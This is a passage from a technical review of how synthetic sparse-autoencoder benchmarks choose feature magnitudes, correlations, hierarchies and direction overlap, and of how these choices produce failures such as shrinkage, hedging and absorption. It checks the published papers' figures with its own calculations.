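O'Neill and colleagues draw magnitudes from a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative and values near zero are the most common. A ReLU SAE needs a second latent for each feature, pointing in the opposite direction, to represent its negative magnitudes. Flipping the sign of a direction and all its magnitudes leaves the data unchanged, so no method could recover the true signs, and O'Neill and colleagues require recovery only up to sign.

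The other three distributions allow no negative values. Korznikov and colleagues use a log-normal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.25. If 0.25 is the standard deviation of the logarithm, 95% of magnitudes lie between 0.61 and 1.63, and almost none are near zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* takes the absolute value of a standard normal sample and adds 0.5, so no magnitude is below 0.5.

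Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw each feature's magnitude from its own normal distribution, cut off at zero. The means fall linearly from 5.0 for the most frequent feature to 4.0 for the rarest, and the standard deviations vary randomly around an average of about 0.6.

Whether a firing counts as weak depends on the interference around it. A silent feature's reading exceeds twice the typical interference on only about 2% of samples, so an SAE could easily mistake firings below that level for silence. The table applies the interference formula to each generator, counting only the other active features.

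| Generator | Magnitude of a firing | Sign | Firings below twice the interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, main setting | standard normal | either | 68% |
| Korznikov and colleagues | log-normal, median 1 | positive | 42% |
| *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* | half-normal plus 0.5 | positive | 24% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, default | normal with mean 4 to 5, cut at zero | positive | under 1% |

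The last figure doesn't account for the scaling of a child feature's magnitude by its parent's, which widens the spread somewhat. Even so, weak firings add very little to that benchmark's difficulty. They matter a good deal in Korznikov and colleagues' generator, even though its magnitudes are all fairly close to 1, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions produce so much interference.

### What a wider spread does

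When magnitudes are more variable, a feature's strong firings are much larger than the interference and show its direction clearly. But its weak firings are hard to distinguish from the interference, so an SAE may fail to detect them even if it has the right direction.

Both effects can be large at the benchmark's settings of 34 active features, 768 dimensions and a mean magnitude of 4.5 before the cut at zero. If only the standard deviation increases, the interference grows too, because it depends on the mean of the squared magnitudes.

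| Standard deviation | Typical interference | Firings below twice the interference | Firings cut to exactly zero | Squared magnitude from the strongest tenth of firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 in 10 million | none | 14% |
| 5 | 1.38 | 36% | 18% | 42% |
| 10 | 2.07 | 49% | 33% | 52% |

At a standard deviation of 10, the strongest tenth of firings exceed 17, more than eight times the interference. They account for half of the feature's squared magnitude, and because the SAE minimizes squared error, they largely determine which direction it learns.

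Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran this experiment, giving all features the same standard deviation, raising it from 0.5 to 10, and training every SAE at an L0 of 25. For every type of SAE, MCC rose while firing F1 and explained variance fell. The arithmetic predicts both the better directions and the worse detection, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the same explanation.

Weak firings don't explain the fall in explained variance well. At a standard deviation of 10, firings below twice the interference carry only about 1% of the squared magnitude, so an SAE could miss all of them with little effect on explained variance. Strong firings are a more likely cause. In this benchmark, a planted direction and its closest neighbour have a cosine of about 0.15, so a firing of magnitude 20 adds about 3 to the projection onto the neighbour, which may be enough to activate the wrong latent.

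The fall in F1 is also hard to attribute to the spread alone, because more magnitudes are cut to zero as the spread grows. The paper counts a feature as firing whenever its indicator $z_i$ is 1, whatever the magnitude. Under that definition, a third of the firings at the widest setting have no effect on the data, so even a perfect detector would score an F1 of only about 0.8. If the code instead leaves those firings out, the number of active features drops from 34 to 23 or fewer, while the SAEs keep an L0 of 25.

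Surprisingly, the plain L1 SAE had the best MCC of all at high spread, though it performed poorly in the paper's other tests. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that they are not sure why. One possible reason is the way an L1 penalty treats weak and strong firings.

### Shrinkage and thresholds

The way L1 SAEs understate magnitudes is called shrinkage. For a latent that should output $c$, the loss $(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at

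$$f = \max\left(c - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

The penalty subtracts the same amount from every firing. With $\lambda = 1$, a firing at 10 becomes 9.5, one at 1 becomes 0.5, and one at 0.4 becomes 0. When magnitudes are all similar, this shrinkage barely changes their relative sizes. A generator with a narrow range of magnitudes therefore understates how much shrinkage distorts them.

Shrinkage may also help L1 SAEs at high spread. Each sample pulls on a latent's direction in proportion to the latent's output. Subtracting a constant large enough to halve the pull of a firing at 1 barely changes the pull of a firing at 20, so the SAE learns its directions mostly from the strong, clean firings. This is a guess, and it can't be the full explanation, because in *Beyond SAEs*, L1 SAEs also beat TopK at finding directions when the number of planted features grew and the magnitude law stayed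 the same. The average cosine after one-to-one matching was 0.98 for both with 3,072 equally frequent features, but with 9,216 it fell to 0.78 for L1 and 0.23 for TopK.

Finding the directions doesn't guarantee accurate magnitudes. In the easier of those two settings, with nearly identical directions, the L1 SAE explained 66% of the variance and the TopK SAE explained 81%. Recomputing the magnitudes for each sample, with the dictionary fixed, raised these figures to 89% and 92%, so both encoders had been estimating magnitudes badly. Shrinkage probably accounts for part of the L1 SAE's larger shortfall.

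On real activations, shrinkage can damage the dictionary as well. *Beyond SAEs* proposes finding each sample's magnitudes under an L1 penalty, then refitting the selected ones without the penalty. On Pythia-160M, adding the refit raised explained variance from 0.69 to 0.92 and the average cosine similarity between dictionaries from different runs from 0.29 to 0.84. Without the refit, 9,767 of the 12,288 latents never fired. That version also needed twice the penalty to reach a similar L0, so the comparison doesn't isolate shrinkage. The effect was smaller on CLIP, an image model, where explained variance rose only from 0.87 to 0.92 and agreement between runs hardly changed.

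Other SAE designs avoid shrinkage by using thresholds, but they differ in which weak firings they keep. A JumpReLU latent has the same threshold on every sample. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations in each sample, so it keeps a firing of magnitude 3 when the others are weak and drops it when many others are stronger. When fewer than $k$ features fire, interference fills the remaining places. Under BatchTopK, whether a weak firing is kept also depends on the firings in other samples.

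These designs stop an SAE from understating strong firings, but they don't help it tell weak firings from interference. A wide range of thresholds work fairly well with the benchmark's default magnitudes, but none do with a standard deviation of 10, because true firings then occur at every level down to zero.

### Presence and value

How much a missed weak firing matters depends on what the magnitude represents. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature indicates whether something is true, such as whether the current token is "cat", and a linear classifier can read this from the activation. A value-coding feature represents a number, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle, and a linear function of the activation gives that number.

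Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the relative positions of pairs of US cities, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Linear probes fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network relied on these coordinates. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only the coordinate directions of the embedding were kept, and to 22% when only those directions were removed. A network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) relied on sines and cosines in the same way. Both networks are small and were trained for a single task, but Prieto and colleagues cite earlier work that found latitude and longitude encoded linearly in language models.

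Most generators with positive magnitudes describe presence-coding features, which are either present or absent and whose magnitude indicates at most how clearly they are present. Longitude is different because every city has one, it can lie on either side of the average, and zero means "in the middle" rather than "absent". A ReLU SAE would need one latent for east and another for west, and shrinkage or a threshold would erase the cities in between. Firing F1 makes little sense for such a feature. The correlation between true and learned magnitudes, which O'Neill and colleagues report, suits it much better. So does their signed normal distribution, even though it looks the least like the output of a ReLU latent. None of the four generators mixes the two kinds of feature, and the proportion of each in a language model is unknown.

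### Magnitudes measured in language models

Most measurements combine magnitude with frequency. Peter and Søgaard computed each latent's mean squared activation over all tokens, including those where it was silent, which equals $p_i \, \mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$. Ranked from highest to lowest, these values roughly follow a power law in the middle range, with exponents between 1.03 and 1.27, and fall faster in the tail. The exponents for frequency alone were nearly as large, so frequency may produce most of the pattern. But latents do differ in typical magnitude. When Peter and Søgaard kept only an SAE's top-ranked latents, ranking by mean squared activation gave better reconstructions than ranking by frequency, whereas the two rankings would be the same if all latents fired equally strongly.

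A similar problem affects *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which added up each latent's activation over all inputs. In the median SAE, 3.3% of latents supplied half of the total, 11.8% supplied three quarters and 26.6% supplied 90%. Uneven frequencies alone can produce a concentration close to this. In Korznikov and colleagues' log-uniform generator, where all features share one magnitude distribution, the corresponding figures are 7%, 14% and 23%.

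Comparing latents within one activation removes some of the ambiguity. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports about 21 active latents in each of 2,000 activations. On average, the strongest supplied 49% of the total latent activation, the next 10%, and the others small and similar amounts. In Korznikov and colleagues' generator, with 20 active features, the strongest supplies about 8%.

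This difference could matter a great deal. If the 19 weaker latents share the remaining 41% equally, each supplies about 2.2% of the total. With random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the interference would be about 1.8% of the total, nearly all of it from the strongest latent. Most active latents would then be less than twice as strong as the interference, whereas almost none are under the benchmark's default settings. The comparison is weaker if the same latent is strongest on nearly every token, because that latent is then really a dense direction, which an encoder can learn to discount. The averages don't show whether this is the case.

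Direct evidence on how magnitudes vary within a single feature is scarce. *ContextBench* (2025), a collection of 205 hand-picked latents from SAEs on Gemma and Llama models, includes five whose activations have two peaks, a type that earlier work had described as especially high-quality. A narrow magnitude distribution would produce this shape, with false alarms just above the threshold and true firings clustered well above them. But these five latents were chosen for their shape, so they don't show how common it is.

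Weak firings are the hardest part to measure, because an SAE with a threshold sets them to zero. Without a threshold, they are hard to distinguish from inactive features. When O'Neill and colleagues ran sparse coding on GPT-2 activations, almost none of the 16,896 values for each token was exactly zero. They got an L0 of about 19 by ignoring values below 0.00001, so the number of active features depended on their choice of cutoff.

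## Which features fire together: correlation and hierarchy

In most of the experiments so far, each planted feature fires independently of the others, but features in real text often occur together. A passage about a goalkeeper probably mentions a ball, and a token that stands for a poodle always stands for a dog. A designer who adds such dependence has to keep each feature's firing probability unchanged. Several of the best-known SAE failures appear only when the features are dependent.

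### How generators plant correlation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a Gaussian copula in their benchmark, which replaces the independent coin tosses with correlated normal numbers. For each sample, the generator draws one standard normal number $g_i$ per feature, with correlations taken from a matrix $\Sigma$. Feature $i$ fires if its number passes a threshold:

$$z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

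Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. A feature with a firing probability of 5% has a threshold of 1.645, which its standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time regardless of its correlations with the others. The correlations therefore change which features fire together without changing any $p_i$. If all correlations are zero, the features fire independently.

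The firings correlate less strongly than the underlying normal numbers, and far less strongly when the features are rare. If two features each fire on 0.2% of samples, roughly the average in this benchmark, and their normal numbers have a correlation of 0.05, they fire together about 1.6 times as often as they would by chance. But when one fires, the other still fires only 0.32% of the time, instead of 0.2%, and the correlation between their firings is about 0.001.

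A full matrix for 16,384 features would hold 134 million separate correlations. The benchmark builds it from a much smaller table $F$, with one row per feature and $r$ columns:

$$\Sigma = F F^{\top} + \text{diag}(\delta)$$

The columns work like $r$ hidden topics. Each feature has a random loading on every topic, and two features correlate positively if their loadings mostly agree and negatively if they mostly disagree. The term $\delta_i$ is the part of a feature's number that no other feature shares, and it brings the total variance to 1. The designer sets the number of topics (the rank $r$, 25 by default) and the typical size of a loading (the scale $s$, 0.1 by default). Since the loadings are random, about as many pairs correlate negatively as positively.

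Putting features into groups is a simpler way to create dependence. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren et al., 2024) tests Mutual Feature Regularization, a method that trains several SAEs side by side and rewards similarity between the directions they learn. The synthetic data has 512 features in 256 dimensions, split into 12 groups. As described, the generator chooses one group per sample and draws three features from it. But the paper reports 36 active features per sample, which equals three from each of the 12 groups, and sets the SAEs to keep 36 latents.

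The two versions produce opposite correlations between features in the same group. If a sample uses only one group, two features from that group fire together about eight times as often as they would by chance. If every group supplies exactly three features, two features from the same group fire together about a third less often than they would by chance. Both figures ignore the modest differences in frequency within a group. It is unclear from the paper which correlation the SAEs' data had.

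### Trees, exclusive siblings and the frequency correction

A weak correlation can't make one feature fire only when another does, so the benchmark arranges 10,880 of its features in 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the lowest level has four children. After the copula has decided which features fire, the generator turns off every child whose parent isn't firing. Siblings are also mutually exclusive, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird, so if several would fire, the generator keeps one at random.

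The generator then multiplies the child's magnitude by the ratio of its parent's magnitude on that sample to the parent's average. If the parent averages 5 and fires at 6, a child magnitude of 4.5 becomes 5.4.

Both rules make children rarer than the designer intended, so the generator raises their chances beforehand. A child with an intended frequency $p_i$ under a parent with frequency $p_P$ gets the sampling probability

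$$\tilde p_i = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p_i}{p_P}\left(1 + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{p_j}{p_P}\right)\right)$$

where the sum runs over its siblings. For example, let a parent fire on 10% of samples and each of its four children on 2%. Given that the parent fires, each child should fire 20% of the time. The formula sets its sampling probability to 32% to allow for lost contests with siblings, and the resulting frequency is 1.97%, very close to the target.

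The correction fails when the children's intended frequencies add up to more than the parent's, because at most one child can fire each time the parent does. This seems to be the norm in the benchmark, where features fill the trees level by level in order of frequency. If the generator rescales its power law linearly to fit the stated highest and lowest probabilities, the children's total exceeds the parent's frequency for more than nine in ten parents, by up to about 60%. Many lower-level features must then fire less often than specified. This would also help explain why the benchmark averages 34 active features per sample when the intended frequencies, under the same assumption, add up to about 59.

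### Hedging: too few latents

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies how correlation between features affects an SAE with fewer latents than features. Its smallest experiment has two perpendicular features, A and B, in 50 dimensions, and an SAE with a single latent. Feature A fires on 25% of samples, always at magnitude 1. Ideally the latent would represent A and ignore B.

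Squared error gives a different answer, which follows from a short calculation. Suppose the latent fires exactly when A does. The bias then settles at the average of the samples on which the latent is silent, and the latent's direction at the difference between the average sample with A and the average sample without it:

$$w = d_A + \big[P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \text{not } A)\big]\, d_B$$

The latent picks up a share of B equal to the change in B's probability when A fires. The table compares this prediction with results from the trained SAEs.

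| Relation between A and B | B's probability when A fires | B's probability when A is silent | Predicted share of B | Share of B in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | none |
| B fires only with A | 20% | 0% | +0.2 | positive, about a quarter of A's |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | +0.1 | positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | negative |

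In the independent case, the formula also predicts a bias of 0.2 along B, and the trained SAE learned exactly this bias. The hierarchical latent contained somewhat more of B than predicted, probably because its encoder also tilted towards B, which raised the latent's output when both features fired.

Chanin and colleagues call this mixing feature hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty removes it only when the features are positively correlated, because the tilted encoder then makes the latent fire on B alone, and the penalty discourages this extra firing. The tilt causes no extra firing in the hierarchical case, where B never fires alone, or in the negative case, so a stronger penalty doesn't remove the mixing.

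Including some of B in A's latent can greatly reduce reconstruction error. In another version, the encoder and decoder share one unit-length direction, there is no bias, A fires alone on 30% of samples, and both features fire on 10%. A latent that represents only A has an average squared error of 0.10. The best latent has a B component 30% as large as its A component and an error of 0.07. If A instead fires alone on 10% of samples and both features fire on 30%, the best latent's B component is 85% as large as its A component, and its error is 0.05, compared with 0.30 for a latent that represents only A. With one latent and no penalty, this kind of SAE finds the direction along which the data are largest on average, much as principal component analysis does.

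In this simple setting, an SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. Many planted-feature tests also give the SAE one latent per feature, so adding correlation to them would not reveal hedging.

### Mixing when L0 is too low

An SAE can have enough latents but activate too few of them on each sample. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses five features in 20 dimensions, all exactly perpendicular so that they don't interfere. Each fires on 40% of samples, so two are active on average. Feature 0 has a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. The SAE is a BatchTopK with five latents.

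With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. The experimenters then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, so that any change would come from the loss rather than a poor initialization. The latents for features 1 to 4 each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of one another. When the correlation was −0.4, the component of feature 0 was negative, and with no correlation there was none. The mixing increased as the correlation grew stronger and as L0 fell further below 2. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents hardly resembled the features.

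The reason is similar to the one for hedging. An SAE limited to an average of 1.8 active latents for every two features that fire must leave out about one firing in ten. If it leaves out feature 0, the other active latents can supply part of its direction, as long as their firing is correlated with feature 0's.

A larger version has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and 11 active features on average. With an L0 of 5, every latent's direction was wrong, and the latents for common features were the furthest off. The trained SAE's squared error was 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the true directions even when it starts with them. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned wrong directions, but many latents remained correct. When L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, the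 SAE still found the true features, but when L0 rose from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong.

*Sparse but Wrong* also proves that mixing features lowers an SAE's error when L0 is too low, but the proof doesn't explain why the sign of the mixing follows the correlation. It assumes an SAE without bias terms. In such an SAE, adding a little of a sometimes omitted feature to another feature's latent lowers the error if the two ever fire together. The size of the gain depends on the product of their magnitudes, which is always positive, so the proof predicts positive mixing even for independent or negatively correlated features. The trained SAEs behaved differently, most likely because they have a bias. The bias can supply the average amount of feature 0, so the latents represent departures from that average, which have the same sign as the correlation.

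These results matter for any test that sets the SAE's L0 to the planted number of active features, as Korznikov and colleagues did. Setting L0 correctly prevents this failure, and independent firing would hide it anyway. The right L0 for a language model is unknown, so an SAE that did well in the test may be used on one at an L0 that the test didn't cover.

### Absorption: a child takes over its parent's direction

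Hierarchy causes errors even when the SAE has a latent for every feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one firing on 25% of samples and the others on 5% each. When all four fire independently, an SAE with four latents recovers them perfectly. When one of the rarer features (the child) fires only if the common one (the parent) does, still on 5% of samples, the child's latent learns the sum of the parent's and the child's directions. The parent's latent keeps the right direction but no longer fires when the child is present. The SAE recovers the two unrelated features as well as before.

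This arrangement makes the SAE's activations sparser, and reconstruction is perfect either way. For example, a parent might fire on 10% of samples and its child on 2%, so the parent fires alone on 8%.

- With one latent for each feature, one latent is active on 8% of samples and two are active on 2%. The average is $0.08 + 2 \times 0.02 = 0.12$ active latents per sample.
- With absorption, a single latent is active in both cases, and the average is $0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10$.

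Absorption saves 0.02 active latents per sample, which is the child's frequency. Chanin and colleagues prove more generally that when a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction moves into the child's latent, the L1 penalty falls by $\delta$ times the child's frequency. Their proof lets the child's direction grow longer as it absorbs the parent. If the SAE has to keep all its directions at length one, the absorbing latent must have an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the L1 penalty in this example falls by about 0.012 instead of 0.02. Absorption still lowers the penalty, and because reconstruction stays perfect, nothing in the loss counteracts that incentive.

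Varying magnitudes work against absorption, because the absorbing latent reproduces parent and child in a fixed ratio and makes errors when the ratio changes. The experimenters tested this by letting the parent's magnitude vary around 1. When parent and child both fired at 1, the parent's latent fired at only 0.22. When the parent's magnitude dropped to 0.75, its latent didn't fire. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. If the child fires without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent outputs 0.67 when both fire and 1 when the parent fires alone.

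The benchmark's rule for magnitudes probably makes absorption easier. Because the child's magnitude rises and falls with the parent's, the ratio between them varies only with the child's own draw. We don't know whether features in a language model keep such steady ratios, so the rule may make absorption look worse than it is, even though it sounds realistic.

A hierarchy can lead to hedging or absorption, depending on the number of latents. If the SAE has a latent for the parent but none for the child, the parent's latent takes on some of the child's direction. If it has a latent for each, the child's latent absorbs the parent. A Matryoshka SAE can show both effects, because its smallest portion behaves like a narrow SAE.

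*Feature Hedging* tries to make these errors cancel by adjusting the weight on the loss of the inner portion. In the encoder, hedging adds a positive component of the child to the parent's latent, and absorption adds a negative one. With one parent and three children, each present on 15% of the parent's firings, a weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect latents. But when the children were present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's firings, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise, 0.17, left some hedging of the most common child and some absorption of the rarest. The test with equal frequencies had therefore overstated how well the method works.

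### How much correlation the benchmark contains

All of these experiments use a few dozen features at most. The benchmark can test whether correlation still matters with 16,384 features, interference and hierarchy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the correlation scale from 0 to 0.25 and trained SAEs with an L0 of 25 and 4,096 latents, few enough for hedging to occur. Correlation had a mild effect. Explained variance rose with correlation for every SAE type except Matryoshka, whose decline they attribute to latents that stopped firing. Firing F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no clear trend. They suggest that interference and hierarchy mask the effect of correlation.

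A calculation from their own formulas suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the generator plants very little correlation. The correlation between two features' normal numbers is a sum of $r$ products of random loadings, each with a standard deviation of $s^2$. The typical correlation is therefore

$$s^2 \sqrt{r}$$

At the default settings, the typical correlation is $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$. To keep the matrix valid, the squared loadings in a feature's row must add up to no more than 1, or $\delta_i$ would be negative. If any row's sum exceeds 0.99, the generator shrinks the loadings of all 16,384 features until the largest sum is 0.99. Among that many rows of 25 loadings, the largest sum of squares is typically about 63 times $s^2$, so this rule takes effect at a scale of about 0.125. Above that scale, the effective $s^2$ stays at $0.99/63$, or about 0.016, and the typical correlation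 stays at about 0.08.

| Scale | Typical correlation without the rule | Typical correlation with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 (default) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

If the code follows the published rule, the settings in the upper half of the sweep all produce almost the same correlation strength, and the strongest setting produces about a quarter of the correlation that the scale suggests.

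The hedging formula converts these correlations into expected mixing. If two features each fire on 0.2% of samples and have an underlying correlation of 0.05, one feature's firing raises the other's probability of firing by 0.12 percentage points. At the ceiling correlation of 0.08, the increase is still only about 0.2 points. In the toy experiment with positive correlation, the change was 10 points, about 80 times the increase at a correlation of 0.05.

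Among 16,383 possible partners, the one most correlated with a given feature typically has an underlying correlation of about 0.2 with it. Because these features are so rare, even that correlation means that when the feature fires, its partner's probability of firing rises by less than one percentage point. A narrow SAE leaves out some 12,000 features, each of which could add a tiny component to a latent. By the same formula, all these components together would lower the latent's cosine with its planted feature by only about 0.01, which could easily look like no clear trend in MCC.

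The hierarchy creates much stronger dependence. A child that is selected from among four siblings a quarter of the time fires on 25% of its parent's firings and never when the parent is off, a difference of 25 percentage points. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are therefore right that hierarchy outweighs correlation in their benchmark, but this follows from the settings they chose and isn't evidence that correlation among features matters little in general.

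They also varied the rank from 1 to 100, with the scale at 0.075, and found practically no effect. They say this was expected because rank changes the pattern of the correlations and not their strength. By the formula above, it changes both, and the typical correlation rises from about 0.006 at rank 1 to 0.056 at rank 100. The null result therefore also holds across a roughly tenfold increase in strength, but only among correlations too weak to have much effect.

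Stronger dependence between rare features is easy to find in language. Suppose two features each fire on 0.2% of tokens, and each fires on a fifth of the tokens where the other does, as might happen with features for a first name and a famous surname. The copula would need an underlying correlation of about 0.7 to produce this. Random loadings can give only a tiny number of pairs a correlation close to that. A matrix with a few groups of strongly linked features would test correlation better than a larger scale would.

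In their hierarchy ablation, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso replaced the standard trees with ones that have two children per feature and go six levels below the root. Matryoshka SAEs again had the best MCC and F1, and Matching Pursuit SAEs the best reconstruction, so the ranking of the SAE types survives a different hierarchy. But the new trees change the number of siblings along with the depth and, counted the same way, contain 16,256 features instead of 10,880. The ablation also has no version without trees, so we can't tell how much of the SAEs' imperfect recovery hierarchy causes, or whether Matryoshka SAEs would still lead without it.

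### The same failures in language models

The best evidence from language models is for absorption, because *A is for Absorption* uses an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. The token "short" always begins with S, so the hierarchy is certain. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, a latent detects tokens that begin with S with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of them but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires on that token instead.

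That latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a supervised classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it supplies a similar amount of the direction. Switching it off reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when the experimenters removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before repeating the test. The model was therefore using the absorbed component, as expected from the toy experiment.

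"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained for the paper on Qwen2 and Llama 3.2. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The paper's count is conservative because it excludes parent latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. But the tests cover only spelling, which has an unusually strict hierarchy, so they don't show how common absorption is among looser categories.

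The evidence for hedging is less direct. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, added 64 new latents, and continued training for another 250 million tokens. They also continued training a copy without the additions. If an old latent had been carrying part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. They measured how far the old latents' directions had shifted along the new ones, and subtracted the shift along random directions. The excess was much larger in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536. One new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost most along its direction responded to the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link to style sheets.

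The dependence on width fits hedging well, but the excess above zero is weaker evidence for it. Random directions spread evenly over the whole space, whereas new latents and ordinary training drift both tend to follow the directions in which activations vary most. They would therefore overlap more than random directions do, even without hedging. A new latent might also take over some of the contexts in which an old one fired, which would change the old latent's direction for a reason other than hedging.

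The evidence for mixing at low L0 is also indirect, because nobody knows a language model's true L0. *Sparse but Wrong* uses the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents as a warning sign, since latents become more alike when many of them take on parts of the same features. On the planted data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that use a few latents also worked best near that point. Most openly released SAEs that report an L0 have one below 100, so if the warning sign is reliable, this kind of mixing is widespread. But on one Gemma layer the average was nearly flat over a long range above 200, so it is more reliable for detecting an L0 that is much too low than for finding the right one.

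None of these measurements gives the correlations between a language model's own features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know how to set the benchmark's correlation or hierarchy to match a real model. Absorption distorts estimates made by counting which SAE latents fire together. When "short" absorbs "starts with S", the parent and child latents stop firing together, so two features that always occur together in the model look mutually exclusive in the SAE.

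## How feature directions are arranged: random versus clustered

Related features may also point in similar directions, whether or not they fire together. Most of the generators so far use random directions, so "poodle" lies no closer to "dog" than to "comma", even if the generator makes "poodle" and "dog" fire together. If related features are close together in a language model, an SAE has to tell apart directions that are much more alike than any in these tests.

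### Random directions and their overlap

Random directions are a sensible default for an experimenter who knows nothing about the real ones. They favour no feature and no dimension, and in a large space they are nearly perpendicular, as the superposition hypothesis requires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also push the directions further apart before they generate any data. Their optional procedure, orthogonalization, uses gradient descent to lower

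$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ortho}} = \sum_{i \neq j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_i (\|d_i\| - 1)^2$$

The first term adds up the squared cosines of all pairs, and the second keeps each direction close to length one.

In a large generator this changes very little. However an experimenter places $N$ unit vectors in $D$ dimensions, their average squared cosine can't fall below

$$\frac{N - D}{D\,(N - 1)}$$

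and random directions already average $1/D$. The table compares the two values for O'Neill and colleagues' generator with 16 features, Korznikov and colleagues' with 3,200, and the benchmark with 16,384.

| Features | Dimensions | Average squared cosine, random | Lowest possible | Mean maximum absolute cosine, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.7 |
| 3,200 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0097 | 0.36 |
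| 16,384 | 768 | 0.00130 | 0.00124 | 0.15 |

Orthogonalization could nearly halve the average squared cosine in the smallest generator. In the benchmark, it can reduce that average by at most 5%, which lowers the typical interference by about 2%.

The last column is the measure of overlap that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report. For each feature, they find the largest absolute cosine with any other feature, and they average these maxima:

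$$\rho_{\text{mm}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i} |d_i \cdot d_j|$$

The value for random directions follows from a short argument. The cosine of two random directions is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{D}$. The chance that it exceeds $t$ standard deviations shrinks roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$, so among $N$ other features the largest cosine lies near the point where $N e^{-t^2/2} = 1$. Solving for $t$ gives

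$$\rho_{\text{mm}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{D}}$$

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the approximation gives 0.16, close to the exact value of 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso omit the factor of 2 from the approximation, which gives only 0.11. This error doesn't affect their overlap values, which they calculate from an exact formula.

### Is it like a billion features in Gemma?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would cause an overlap of about 0.15 in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Their exact formula gives 0.14 for a billion random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the rounded size they use, and 0.13 in the model's actual 2,304. Both values are close to 0.15, but overlap depends on the number of features only through its logarithm, so a small difference in overlap corresponds to an enormous difference in that number. Reaching 0.15 in 2,304 dimensions would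 take roughly a trillion features.

Equal overlap also doesn't make two generators equally hard. In the benchmark, where 34 features are active, the simple detector misses about 18% of true firings when its threshold allows one false alarm per sample. For a billion features in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 1% with 34 active and almost 90% with 100 active. The overlap is 0.13 in both billion-feature cases, because $\rho_{\text{mm}}$ doesn't depend on how many features are active.

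The measure also depends only on each feature's closest neighbour, so a feature with one neighbour at a cosine of 0.5 scores the same as a feature with fifty, whether or not the neighbours ever fire at the same time. It also discards the sign of the cosine. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained Elhage and colleagues' toy autoencoder on 20 independent features in ten dimensions. The features settled into ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension. This arrangement has a $\rho_{\text{mm}}$ of 1, the highest possible value, even though it spreads the features evenly over the space and a ReLU can remove the negative interference between opposites.

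### Changing the number of dimensions

To see how overlap affects SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the benchmark's number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping its 16,384 features. By their formula, $\rho_{\text{mm}}$ falls from about 0.25 at the smallest size to about 0.11 at the largest. They trained all SAEs at an L0 of 25 and increased the number of training samples from about 103 million at the smallest size to 303 million at the largest, because SAEs in larger spaces have more weights to learn.

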